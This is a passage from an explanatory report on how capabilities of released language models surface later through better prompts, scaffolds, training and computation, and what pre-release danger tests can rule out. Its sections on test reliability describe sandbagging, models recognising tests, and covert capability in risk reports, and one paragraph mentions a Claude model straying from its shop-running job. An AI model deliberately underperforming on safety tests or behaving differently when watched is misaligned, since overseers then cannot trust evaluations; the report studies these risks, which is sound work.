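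Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The starting models for programming and the picture problems had already had some post-training. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On one set of science and maths problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

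Some successes in maths could have been lucky guesses, since the computer checked only the final answer, so the researchers read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for 5 of 6 competition problems. These samples are small, but the programming results support this finding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

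Training on solutions written by a stronger model had a different effect. A small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that it learned new ways to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Dating those abilities from the base model's release would probably overstate how long they went unrecognised.

The findings about reinforcement learning have been disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model, so their results may not hold for reasoning models trained that long.

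It is also hard to show that a base model can't solve a problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats success as practically impossible if a model fails 128 times out of 128. But by the paper's own calculation, a model with that record could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%. At 2.3%, it would usually succeed at least once in another 100 attempts.

A model whose true success rate is near zero may still have all the important skills, because errors accumulate over many steps, as they did for GPT-3. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Training can make such a model far more useful without teaching it any new steps.

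Whether a 2% chance of success counts as a capability depends on how easily someone can pick out the successes. A programmer can run 100 candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that passes, which makes the model fairly reliable with modest effort. With an essay or a long proof that nobody can check automatically, someone has to find the two good attempts in 100 by hand. The base model can then produce a good answer but doesn't yet have a usable capability.

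### What a model can reach on a budget

Li and Liu try to settle the dispute with the concept of *accessible support*, which is everything a model can produce in practice with limited computing and training. Training reveals an ability if it makes something within this range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range.

They point out that many kinds of reinforcement learning keep the trained model close to the original. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer changes like this:

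new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(reward/β)

The number β sets how strongly the training keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^5, or about 148, and the model becomes right 75% of the time. The training only favoured answers that the model already gave, even though a jump from 2% to 75% can look like a new ability.

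If the model's chance of a correct answer is one in a billion, the same training would in theory raise it to about one in seven million. In practice it would probably have no effect, because the model has to succeed before the training can reward it. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their training runs. Eight attempts include at least one success about 15% of the time if each has a 2% chance, but almost never if each has a one-in-a-billion chance.

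Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities. Some problems need a long series of unlikely steps, and a model without help will almost never complete them all. Developers can help by rewarding good intermediate steps, searching through many partial solutions or giving the model tools. Li and Liu attribute the new ability to this extra help, not to the reward alone. They also argue that training on examples can do more than reveal existing abilities, since the examples may come from a stronger model.

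The weakness of their test is that the boundary depends on the budget, which they give no standard way to set. Suppose a model solves a problem about once in 10,000 attempts and a computer can check the answers. If each attempt costs a dollar, a solution costs around $10,000. If the price per attempt later falls to a hundredth of a cent, a solution costs about a dollar. The model hasn't changed, but anyone can now afford a solution that few people would have paid for before. The lag should then be measured from when the price fell, even if the model came out years earlier.

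## What released models did later with better methods

Further training may add abilities to a model, so the strongest evidence that people overlooked an ability comes from cases where the weights stayed the same and only the way of using the model changed. GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning was one such case. Later models provide others, but some are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies often update a model without changing its name.

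### A better prompt

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on MedQA in March 2023, the month of the model's release. MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 got 78.9% right when the prompt contained only the question, and 81.4% when it also contained five solved examples. The researchers had deliberately kept their prompts simple and expected better ones to raise the score, but their own quick attempts at improving them didn't help much. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step brought no benefit on a similar exam, and examples chosen by doctors worked about as well as random ones.

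Eight months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported 90.2% on MedQA with a method called Medprompt. For each exam question, software finds the five most similar questions in a separate collection. The prompt shows those five with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier, excluding any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the method uses the most common answer.

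The team had set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine tests until the method was finished. GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest, so the researchers had probably not just tuned Medprompt to the questions they could see. Medprompt's main techniques, written reasoning and voting among several answers, both dated from 2022. The eight-month delay was therefore mostly the time it took somebody to combine known methods carefully.

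However, prompting may not explain the whole gain. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, mention that Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023, whereas the 81.4% came from the original GPT-4. A fairer starting point is the 83.8% that the November paper reports for a prompt with five fixed examples and reasoning written by experts. Replacing that reasoning with GPT-4's own raised the score to 86.9%. If those runs used the same version as the full method, better prompting and voting added about six points rather than nine.

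The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives a cleaner comparison. It scored 84.4% when given only the questions, about 88% with solved examples and about 92% with Medprompt. Running the whole test cost about $5 with the examples and $50 with Medprompt. But Medprompt was nine months old when this version came out, so the gain involved no new discovery. Most of the researchers in all three studies worked for Microsoft, and the rest worked for OpenAI. Both companies sell access to these models.

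People still find new prompting tricks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports that models answer better when the prompt requires them to justify the answer afterwards. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, models averaged 21.8% when they had to add a justification and 20.2% when they had to add a summary instead. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the averages were 45.3% and 43.5%. The proposed explanation is that a model partly prepares its later words while it writes the earlier ones, so having to defend an answer affects which answer it gives. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from having LaMDA write its reasoning after the answer, but their experiment could easily have missed an effect this small.

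### A better scaffold

In late 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a model after its main training (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*). One was LATS, a scaffold that lets a model try several actions, test the results, reflect on its failures and return to the most promising attempt. With LATS, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did better on a programming test than its successor, GPT-4, did with an ordinary prompt.

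LATS needed about 80 times as much computation per problem because it considered five options at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice for each option. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, it scored 71, compared with 32 for ReAct, an earlier scaffold. Both figures were reported by the team that developed LATS, and that team had more reason to tune its own method than ReAct.

GPT-3.5 had been public for about a year by then. Somebody had to design and write the scaffold first, so the model's users had not simply missed a setting. The result still shows that a scaffold alone could make an older model outperform a newer one on some tasks.

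### More computation per answer

ARC-AGI is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, used it to solve 50% of a public set of these puzzles. As he explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule, and chose among them by checking which worked on the puzzle's examples.

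ARC Prize, which runs a contest on the puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o1 results* that the method scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Each doubling of the number of programs raised accuracy by about the same number of points. Ten more doublings would require about a thousand times as many programs.

Some people suspected that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles during training. A follow-up comment on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports that the method later ranked first on a leaderboard with less exposed puzzles, ahead of programs that had beaten it on the public ones.

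The critics' better objection was that much of the credit belonged to Greenblatt. He had studied the puzzles, devised a strategy and written detailed prompts, and GPT-4o had carried out part of the plan. ARC Prize adds that brute-force search can solve at least half the puzzles without any AI. Although the model itself had not changed, whether the result counts as a capability of GPT-4o depends on how much human work is considered modest effort.

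The same question arises when researchers try smaller models on the software flaws that Anthropic credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding. Explaining what is wrong with ten suspicious lines is much easier than finding those lines in an operating system. If the tester supplies the lines, the newer model has already done most of the searching. A fair retest would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and would count each model's false alarms. Both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in whether customers think they need the newest model, since Anthropic sells it and other companies build security tools on cheaper ones.

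Extra computation doesn't help with everything. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tested the model Qwen3.6-35B with extended reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised its score in 18 of 20 groups of questions from exams for teachers. The two exceptions tested judgement about how to teach rather than knowledge of a subject.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) simulated repeated attempts and concluded that better checking of the answers could raise scores even for models already trained to reason at length.

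### Further training

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, compared with GPT-4o's 84.4%. On the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, which was held too late to be in o1-preview's training data, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4o scored 92.7%.

Many people assume that o1-preview is GPT-4o with extra training, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If they are right, GPT-4o could be improved a lot within months of its release. This is a weaker example of an overlooked ability than Medprompt, because the extra training may have created some of the ability rather than revealed it.

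The new training also made some old methods unnecessary. Nori and colleagues found that solved examples, which had helped GPT-4, lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA. Voting among several answers still helped on every test.

### Gains measured in training compute

It is hard to say whether nine points on a medical exam is a bigger improvement than 39 points on HotpotQA. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each gain into the extra computing power, or compute, that developers would have needed to achieve it by training a larger model. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of some method, and a model without the method would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then

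compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so the larger version took about nine times as much. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller version's score on GSM8K by more than the increase in size did, so the compute-equivalent gain from prompting was at least about nine.

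| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on school maths | up to 10 times as much |
| LATS scaffold | over 10 on programming | about 80 times as much |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on school maths | about 200 times as much |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | none on translation, over 20 on factual questions | about the same |
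| Training to follow instructions | none on many language tests, over 3,900 at following instructions | about the same |

Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues could estimate were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The highest figures mean less than they seem to. The 3,900 is based on how often people preferred the trained model's answers, which is what the training aimed to increase. A gain can also look enormous because larger models barely improve on the test. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test when they fitted a straight line to the scores of a PaLM model that Google had trained further on scientific papers. They considered some of these estimates implausible.

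Even the figure in the worked example is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the jump from 62 to 540 billion parameters helped less than it should have. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in newer models. They also relied on published results, and inventors tend to publish the tests on which their methods do well. Multiplying the gains from different methods could also overstate their combined effect, because several methods may fix the same mistakes.

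A compute-equivalent gain corresponds roughly to a length of time. If the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth. A method with that gain would let an existing model match a model trained with the compute typical 20 months later, but only on the test used to measure the gain.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to models like o1. For each family of models, it fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores, then used the curve to estimate how many times as much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. The estimate for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 times on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was 10 times, with a range from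 1 (no gain) to 100.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI split the gain between better training and longer thinking. Each contributed roughly a factor of three. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet with more training, which is only a guess.

Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined. Reasoning models were hardly better at working out where a photograph was taken, for instance. The largest gains were on problems such as maths, where a computer can easily check the answer.

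### How far old base models can go

Gains from individual methods don't show how much more a model could improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this using the scores of more than 7,000 models, most of them versions of open-weight base models that companies and hobbyists had trained further. For each amount of compute used to train the base model, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained versions exceed, which they treat as the limit of what current post-training can achieve.

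They describe the limit with an S-shaped curve:

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the most that extra compute can add to the score, and a and b set where and how steeply the curve rises. The fit penalises errors unequally so that the curve follows the best models rather than the average ones. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total penalty, and a model one point below adds 0.02. This total is lowest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve.

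To see whether the limit was moving, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the limit had not moved, about 2% of the newer models should beat the old curve. They did this for four periods, the last ending in March 2025. The table gives the attainable score for a base model trained with 10^24 operations.

| Test | What it measures | Attainable score | Change over time |
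|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | stable |
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | stable |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | stable |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% | rose at first |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition maths | 54% | rose the most |

Post-training had therefore levelled off on four of the six tests. Base models already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on maths and following instructions. This suggests post-training can greatly improve how a model uses what it knows, but adds little to its general knowledge.

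Scores at a given amount of compute can also rise because newer base models are better, so a rise doesn't by itself show that older models could do more. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, and separated the most recent of them by whether they were built on old or new families of base models. The earlier limits held almost everywhere except on MATH, and even there the progress came mainly from models with the most training compute.

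The attainable MATH score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while their MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. The later scores come from different models of the same size, which developers had trained differently and often on much more text. The increases therefore don't show that a 13-billion-parameter model from 2022 had an unrecognised ability to solve 94% of the MATH problems.

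A single model's score can also be misleading. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH, while the next best versions of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The makers of the top-scoring version may have trained it on the test questions, although Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate. Zhang and colleagues use the top 2% of scores rather than the single best partly to keep such cases from distorting the limit.

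The same precaution would hide a real discovery. If one group found a much better way to draw out an old model's abilities and nobody else used it, the resulting score would look like another outlier. The limit is an estimate of what many people have managed to do, so a capability that almost everyone has overlooked could be well above it. People also have little reason to spend much money on an old model when they can download a better one for free.

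### Whether the overhang is growing

People who work on AI safety disagree about how large the elicitation overhang now is. Those who think it is large and dangerous point out that most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release. Companies have since raced to build new models instead of studying the ones they have, and few researchers still work on GPT-3 or Llama 2. If they are right, plans that call for a halt once a model shows some dangerous ability could come too late, because existing models might already have it.

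Sceptics ask for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. The usual answer is that nobody can name one yet, just as nobody in 2020 could have listed what people would later get GPT-3 to do. That answer is reasonable, since undiscovered abilities are hard to list, but people could give the same answer if there were nothing left to find.

The main argument against a growing overhang is that the overhang has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out the abilities that are easiest to reach. Medprompt's history fits this view. Its elaborate prompting raised GPT-4's score by several points, and o1-preview then scored even higher with a plain question. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate fits too, but it also shows that the overhang was large in 2024, just before developers began to use it up.

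Better scaffolds may also add less than they once did. Claude Opus 4 reportedly scored 67% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, with little more than a command line, and its best reported result was 74%. Some people who doubt the overhang also say that waiting six months for developers to improve their training has tended to help more than working on a scaffold.

Most of this evidence comes from coding and maths, where developers have tried hardest and computers can check the results. The overhang could be larger in messier work, such as running a business. A Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a small shop strayed from its job in various ways, and Anthropic thought better prompts and tools would fix many of the mistakes. But Anthropic sells the model, so it has a reason to blame the prompts and tools. Models may also be worse at such work.

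Those who think the overhang has shrunk propose limiting the uncertainty by assuming that a model could do as well on untidy tasks as on similar tasks developers have trained it for. That is a cautious assumption if the training has brought out nearly everything the model can do. If it hasn't, the model could have the same hidden potential on both kinds of task, and comparing them would not reveal it.

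They also accept some exceptions. Spending far more on computation per answer might give people the abilities of future models 6 to 12 months early, though few would pay for it. A determined group might also get considerably more help with biological weapons from existing models than anyone has yet shown. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them.

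## What tests before release can rule out

Before a company releases a model, its testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or do other serious harm. If the model fails even with good prompts, tools and extra training, the company concludes that users won't get it to succeed either. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and a later discovery could prove any of them wrong.

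| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The test tasks resemble the real danger | A user finds an easier route to the same harm |
| The testers elicit at least as well as any user will | A user finds a better prompt or scaffold |
| The model does as well in the test as it would in use | It refuses or underperforms only in the test |
| Conditions after release stay the same | Computation gets cheaper, or someone trains the model further |

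A better prompt can overturn a test result. GPT-3 scored 8% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, with the usual prompt and 44% when the prompt included worked steps. If OpenAI had decided in 2020 to hold the model back at a score of 40% or more, it would have released it after testing with only the usual prompt.

Testers can also miss a capability by chance. As in the insecticide example, 300 failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, users who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times. In general, n failures in a row rule out success rates above roughly 3/n, so testers would need about 30,000 failures to be confident that users should expect no more than one success in 10,000 attempts. This assumes that the users' methods are no better than the testers'.

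We also learn little about a model's limits from the tests it fails if it passes too many of the others. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, hoping to set a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR (2026) reported that the tasks couldn't establish a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

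### Prompting a willing model or training it for the task

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines when a test like this gives a reliable upper limit on the harm a model could do. It distinguishes what a person could get a model to do from what the model might do on its own in use but not in a test.

For the human part, the company has to compare its testers with the people it is worried about. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, but it is smaller and less skilled than everyone who works on open-weight models combined. When those people publish a better method, the testers can read about it as easily as the terrorists can. The comparison is therefore fairly convincing evidence about methods known on the day of the test, but it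 is no evidence about methods that nobody has published yet.

It is harder to know whether the model itself underperforms in the test. One approach is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. This is convenient because the same version can be used to test many abilities. Redwood Research lists reasons why a model might do worse than it could, such as an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating what a person would write. If such a tendency affects many kinds of task, training the model to be helpful should remove most of it.

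That leaves *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that sandbagged only on the few most important tests might never do so during its helpfulness training, in which case the training wouldn't correct it. The company therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. It could show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that the model's scores fit the trend from earlier models, or that the model does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Redwood Research thought the models of the time weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging, but each new model needs a new assessment.

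The other approach is to train the model on the dangerous task, or on tasks like it, and then test it on examples it hasn't seen. If the model would sandbag in the test, it should also sandbag during training, which penalises poor performance until the sandbagging stops. This supports a stronger conclusion, because the company doesn't have to assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

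However, the training has to cover the right tasks. Suppose a company has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task and that task is in the test set, the training will miss it. The training signal can also be too weak, because people may not be able to demonstrate the best strategy or recognise it when a model uses it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one left to its own approach.

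Training on the dangerous task can also teach the model something new, so the test can't reliably show when the model gained an ability. It may still work as a safety test. If outsiders can train the model too, it matters little whether training reveals an ability or creates one. The test may overstate the risk if the company keeps the weights and allows no further training.

Neither approach can account for a scaffold that somebody invents a year later. Redwood Research recommends forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance, but this works only while the company controls the model.

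### What the rules require after release

The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models one way to comply with the Act, though they may choose others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a company follows the code, its testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Their methods must match both the skills of likely misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Elicitation can include adding tools, scaffolds, further training or more computation per answer.

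The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the timetable as a full risk assessment just before release, lighter tests throughout the model's life, and another assessment before any update to the Model Report, the document in which the company justifies the release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to update that report if it has good reason to think the justification no longer holds, for instance because new tools or further training have changed what the model can do. For a company's most capable models, the update is due at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code also asks for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but gives no number.

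The leading companies' frameworks have specified when to test again. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of progress in further training. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The companies have since rewritten all three documents, so these intervals reflect how long developers once expected a test result to stay valid and may not match their current commitments.

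The longer the interval between tests, the larger the margin has to be. Suppose better elicitation improves a model each year by as much as tripling its training compute would. A company that tests every six months then needs a margin of 3^0.5, or about 1.7-fold, plus something for the time it takes to respond. If the company can't withdraw the model and people use it for five years, the margin has to be 3^5, or 243-fold. That is probably too high, since gains tend to slow once people have tried the easy methods. But a margin that is ample for a model the company can retest and withdraw can be far too small for one it can't withdraw.

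### Taking a model back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after release. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. If that turns out to be wrong, Anthropic can block more requests, restrict access further or switch the model off.

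This protection works only if the company notices the new ability before someone does serious harm with it, and a user who finds it may keep it secret. The company also has to prevent theft of the weights, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as one whose weights were published.

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies people already have. It is also less able to monitor use or update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The European Commission's enforcement powers, due to begin on 2 August 2026, include model recalls. A recall could stop a company from distributing an open model, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers.

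Outsiders may discover a dangerous ability sooner in an open model than in a hosted one, because they can try further training as well as new prompts. By then, however, the only remedy may be to fix whatever the model can attack.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Refusals offer little protection in an open model, since removing them takes only a few training examples. The Chinese company Moonshot instead tried to keep a model from learning an ability. Its engineers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks, and it planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

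Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports the scores, including those of two other open-weight models, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

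| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Leaving the data out lowered the success rate by only about a tenth, from 90.5% to 81%, though it doubled the failure rate. Most of the ability seems to come from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The scores don't show how much training an outsider would need to restore the missing part. Restoring it would probably take more training than unlocking a hidden ability, which can take a single example, but the outsider would start from a model that already solves four tasks in five.

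The improvement over Kimi K3 is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests before release. In a July 2026 UK–US study, K3 scored 32.2% on a different set of hacking tests, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training. So a tester who called K3 weak at hacking in July was right at the time, but within about three months further training had made it good at hacking.

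Moonshot used a lot of computing power and may have created much of the skill, so this isn't a clear case of an overlooked ability. Few outsiders could afford to do the same, but a government or a large company could. A test meant to cover everything people might later do with open weights would have to allow for them.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with existing models. It aims not to publish open weights that push hacking ability beyond the best available, and reports that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The comparison is a sensible way to judge the added risk if attackers can already use the better models, but they may not be able to, because the companies that host those models can block hacking requests and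 ban users. An open model that ranks lower could still be the best one an attacker can use freely.

### Safe because it isn't capable enough

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to cause harm without being caught. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities might be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

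In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to how it trained the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

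A low rating based on a model's limited capability is only as reliable as the elicitation used to measure that capability. If a company had good evidence that the model wouldn't try to cause harm, a better scaffold would matter less. Without that evidence, a new method that makes the model much more capable also removes the main reason for calling it safe. The review is itself limited because it was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

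METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with extensive access, and months after the date in question, METR couldn't rule out that the models had been more capable than Anthropic had judged.

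Newer models leave less room for such errors. METR (2026) gave its view of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 23 September, about three weeks after the release of Fable 5.1. It found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results can be checked. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but wasn't certain.

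## How the delays compare

Measured delays range from about a month to more than a thousand years. Part of that range is real, and part arises because researchers chose different events as the start and end of the delay.

| Evidence | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag | Longest lags | Who was searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected papers | publication | frequent citation | none: about 1 in 1,000 wakes | 101 years | readers, often from other fields |
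| Overlooked solutions to Erdős problems | publication | someone connects solution and problem | unknown | 64 years | a few mathematicians, later AI |
| Ideas whose discoverer gives up | idea dropped | someone else publishes it | 23–34 years (estimate) | unknown | specialists in the same field |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | earliest plausible date | working example | under 50 years for 64% | over 1,000 years | inventors, few of them before 1800 |
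| Materials and medicines | first made | someone observes the property | unknown | over a century | a few laboratories |
| Secret software flaws | private discovery | public knowledge | mean of 6.9 years | over 9.5 years for a quarter | security specialists |
| Flaws in public code | flaw enters the code | discovery or repair | median of 4.2 years in encryption software | 27 years | programmers, automated tools, later AI |
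| Chess on home computers | fast enough computer | program stronger than any human | one case: 12 years | – | chess programmers |
| GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3 paper | users get it to work | one case: 2 months | 2 years until researchers recognised it | hobbyists |
| Better methods for later models | release | higher score | 1–12 months in three cases | about a year | AI researchers |

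The median for encryption software comes from *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), which measured the time from the version that introduced each flaw to the version that fixed it. Only three of the study's eight code libraries had enough data. The study could count only flaws that somebody had found, so the true median is probably higher.

### Putting the lags on one scale

If people find capabilities at a constant hazard rate of r per year, they find half of a group within 0.69/r years. A median wait of 10 years therefore implies a rate of about 7% a year, while a mean wait of 10 years implies 10%. Some of the results fit this scale reasonably well.

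| Evidence | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| Medical papers already ignored for five years | about 0.1% |
| Major inventions, from the earliest plausible date | 2% over the first 50 years |
| Ordinary scientific ideas whose discoverer gives up | 2–3% |
| Major inventions, from the date when building them was straightforward | at least 7% over the first 10 years |
| Secret software flaws | 14% |

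The two rates for inventions describe the same inventions, so the choice of feasibility date alone changes the answer more than threefold.

The other rates are rough too. Clancy describes a search by Bikard (2020) for pairs of papers that other authors regularly cite together, a sign of independent discovery. Bikard found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or less than 0.04%, but the method could detect only papers cited several times. For software flaws, the rate could be much higher than 14%. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, who ran a company that sold secret flaws, said they lasted about a year on average and three years at most. Flaws for sale may become public sooner than others because every customer could leak them. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, also warn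 that the chance of rediscovery can change a lot with the length of the period studied.

Several figures can't go on this scale. The 15 highest-scoring papers in the study by Ke and colleagues went largely unnoticed for 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. They scored highly partly because they had gone unnoticed for so long, so the rate of 1% a year implied by that median isn't typical. The same problem affects DDT, magnesium diboride and the oldest software flaws, whose stories people tell because the delays were long.

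For papers, the rate also depends on how many citations count as waking. Van Raan found 1,035,533 physics papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Over the next ten years, 389 of them averaged at least 5 citations a year, 41 at least 10, seven at least 20 and none reached 50. At the threshold of 5 citations a year, the results were similar in chemistry (265 of about 1.17 million) and in engineering and computer science (367 of about 1.16 million).

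A rate estimated from a single case is too imprecise to be of much use. Users took two months to find GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a mean wait of anywhere from about two weeks to six and a half years.

### Why the hazard rate falls

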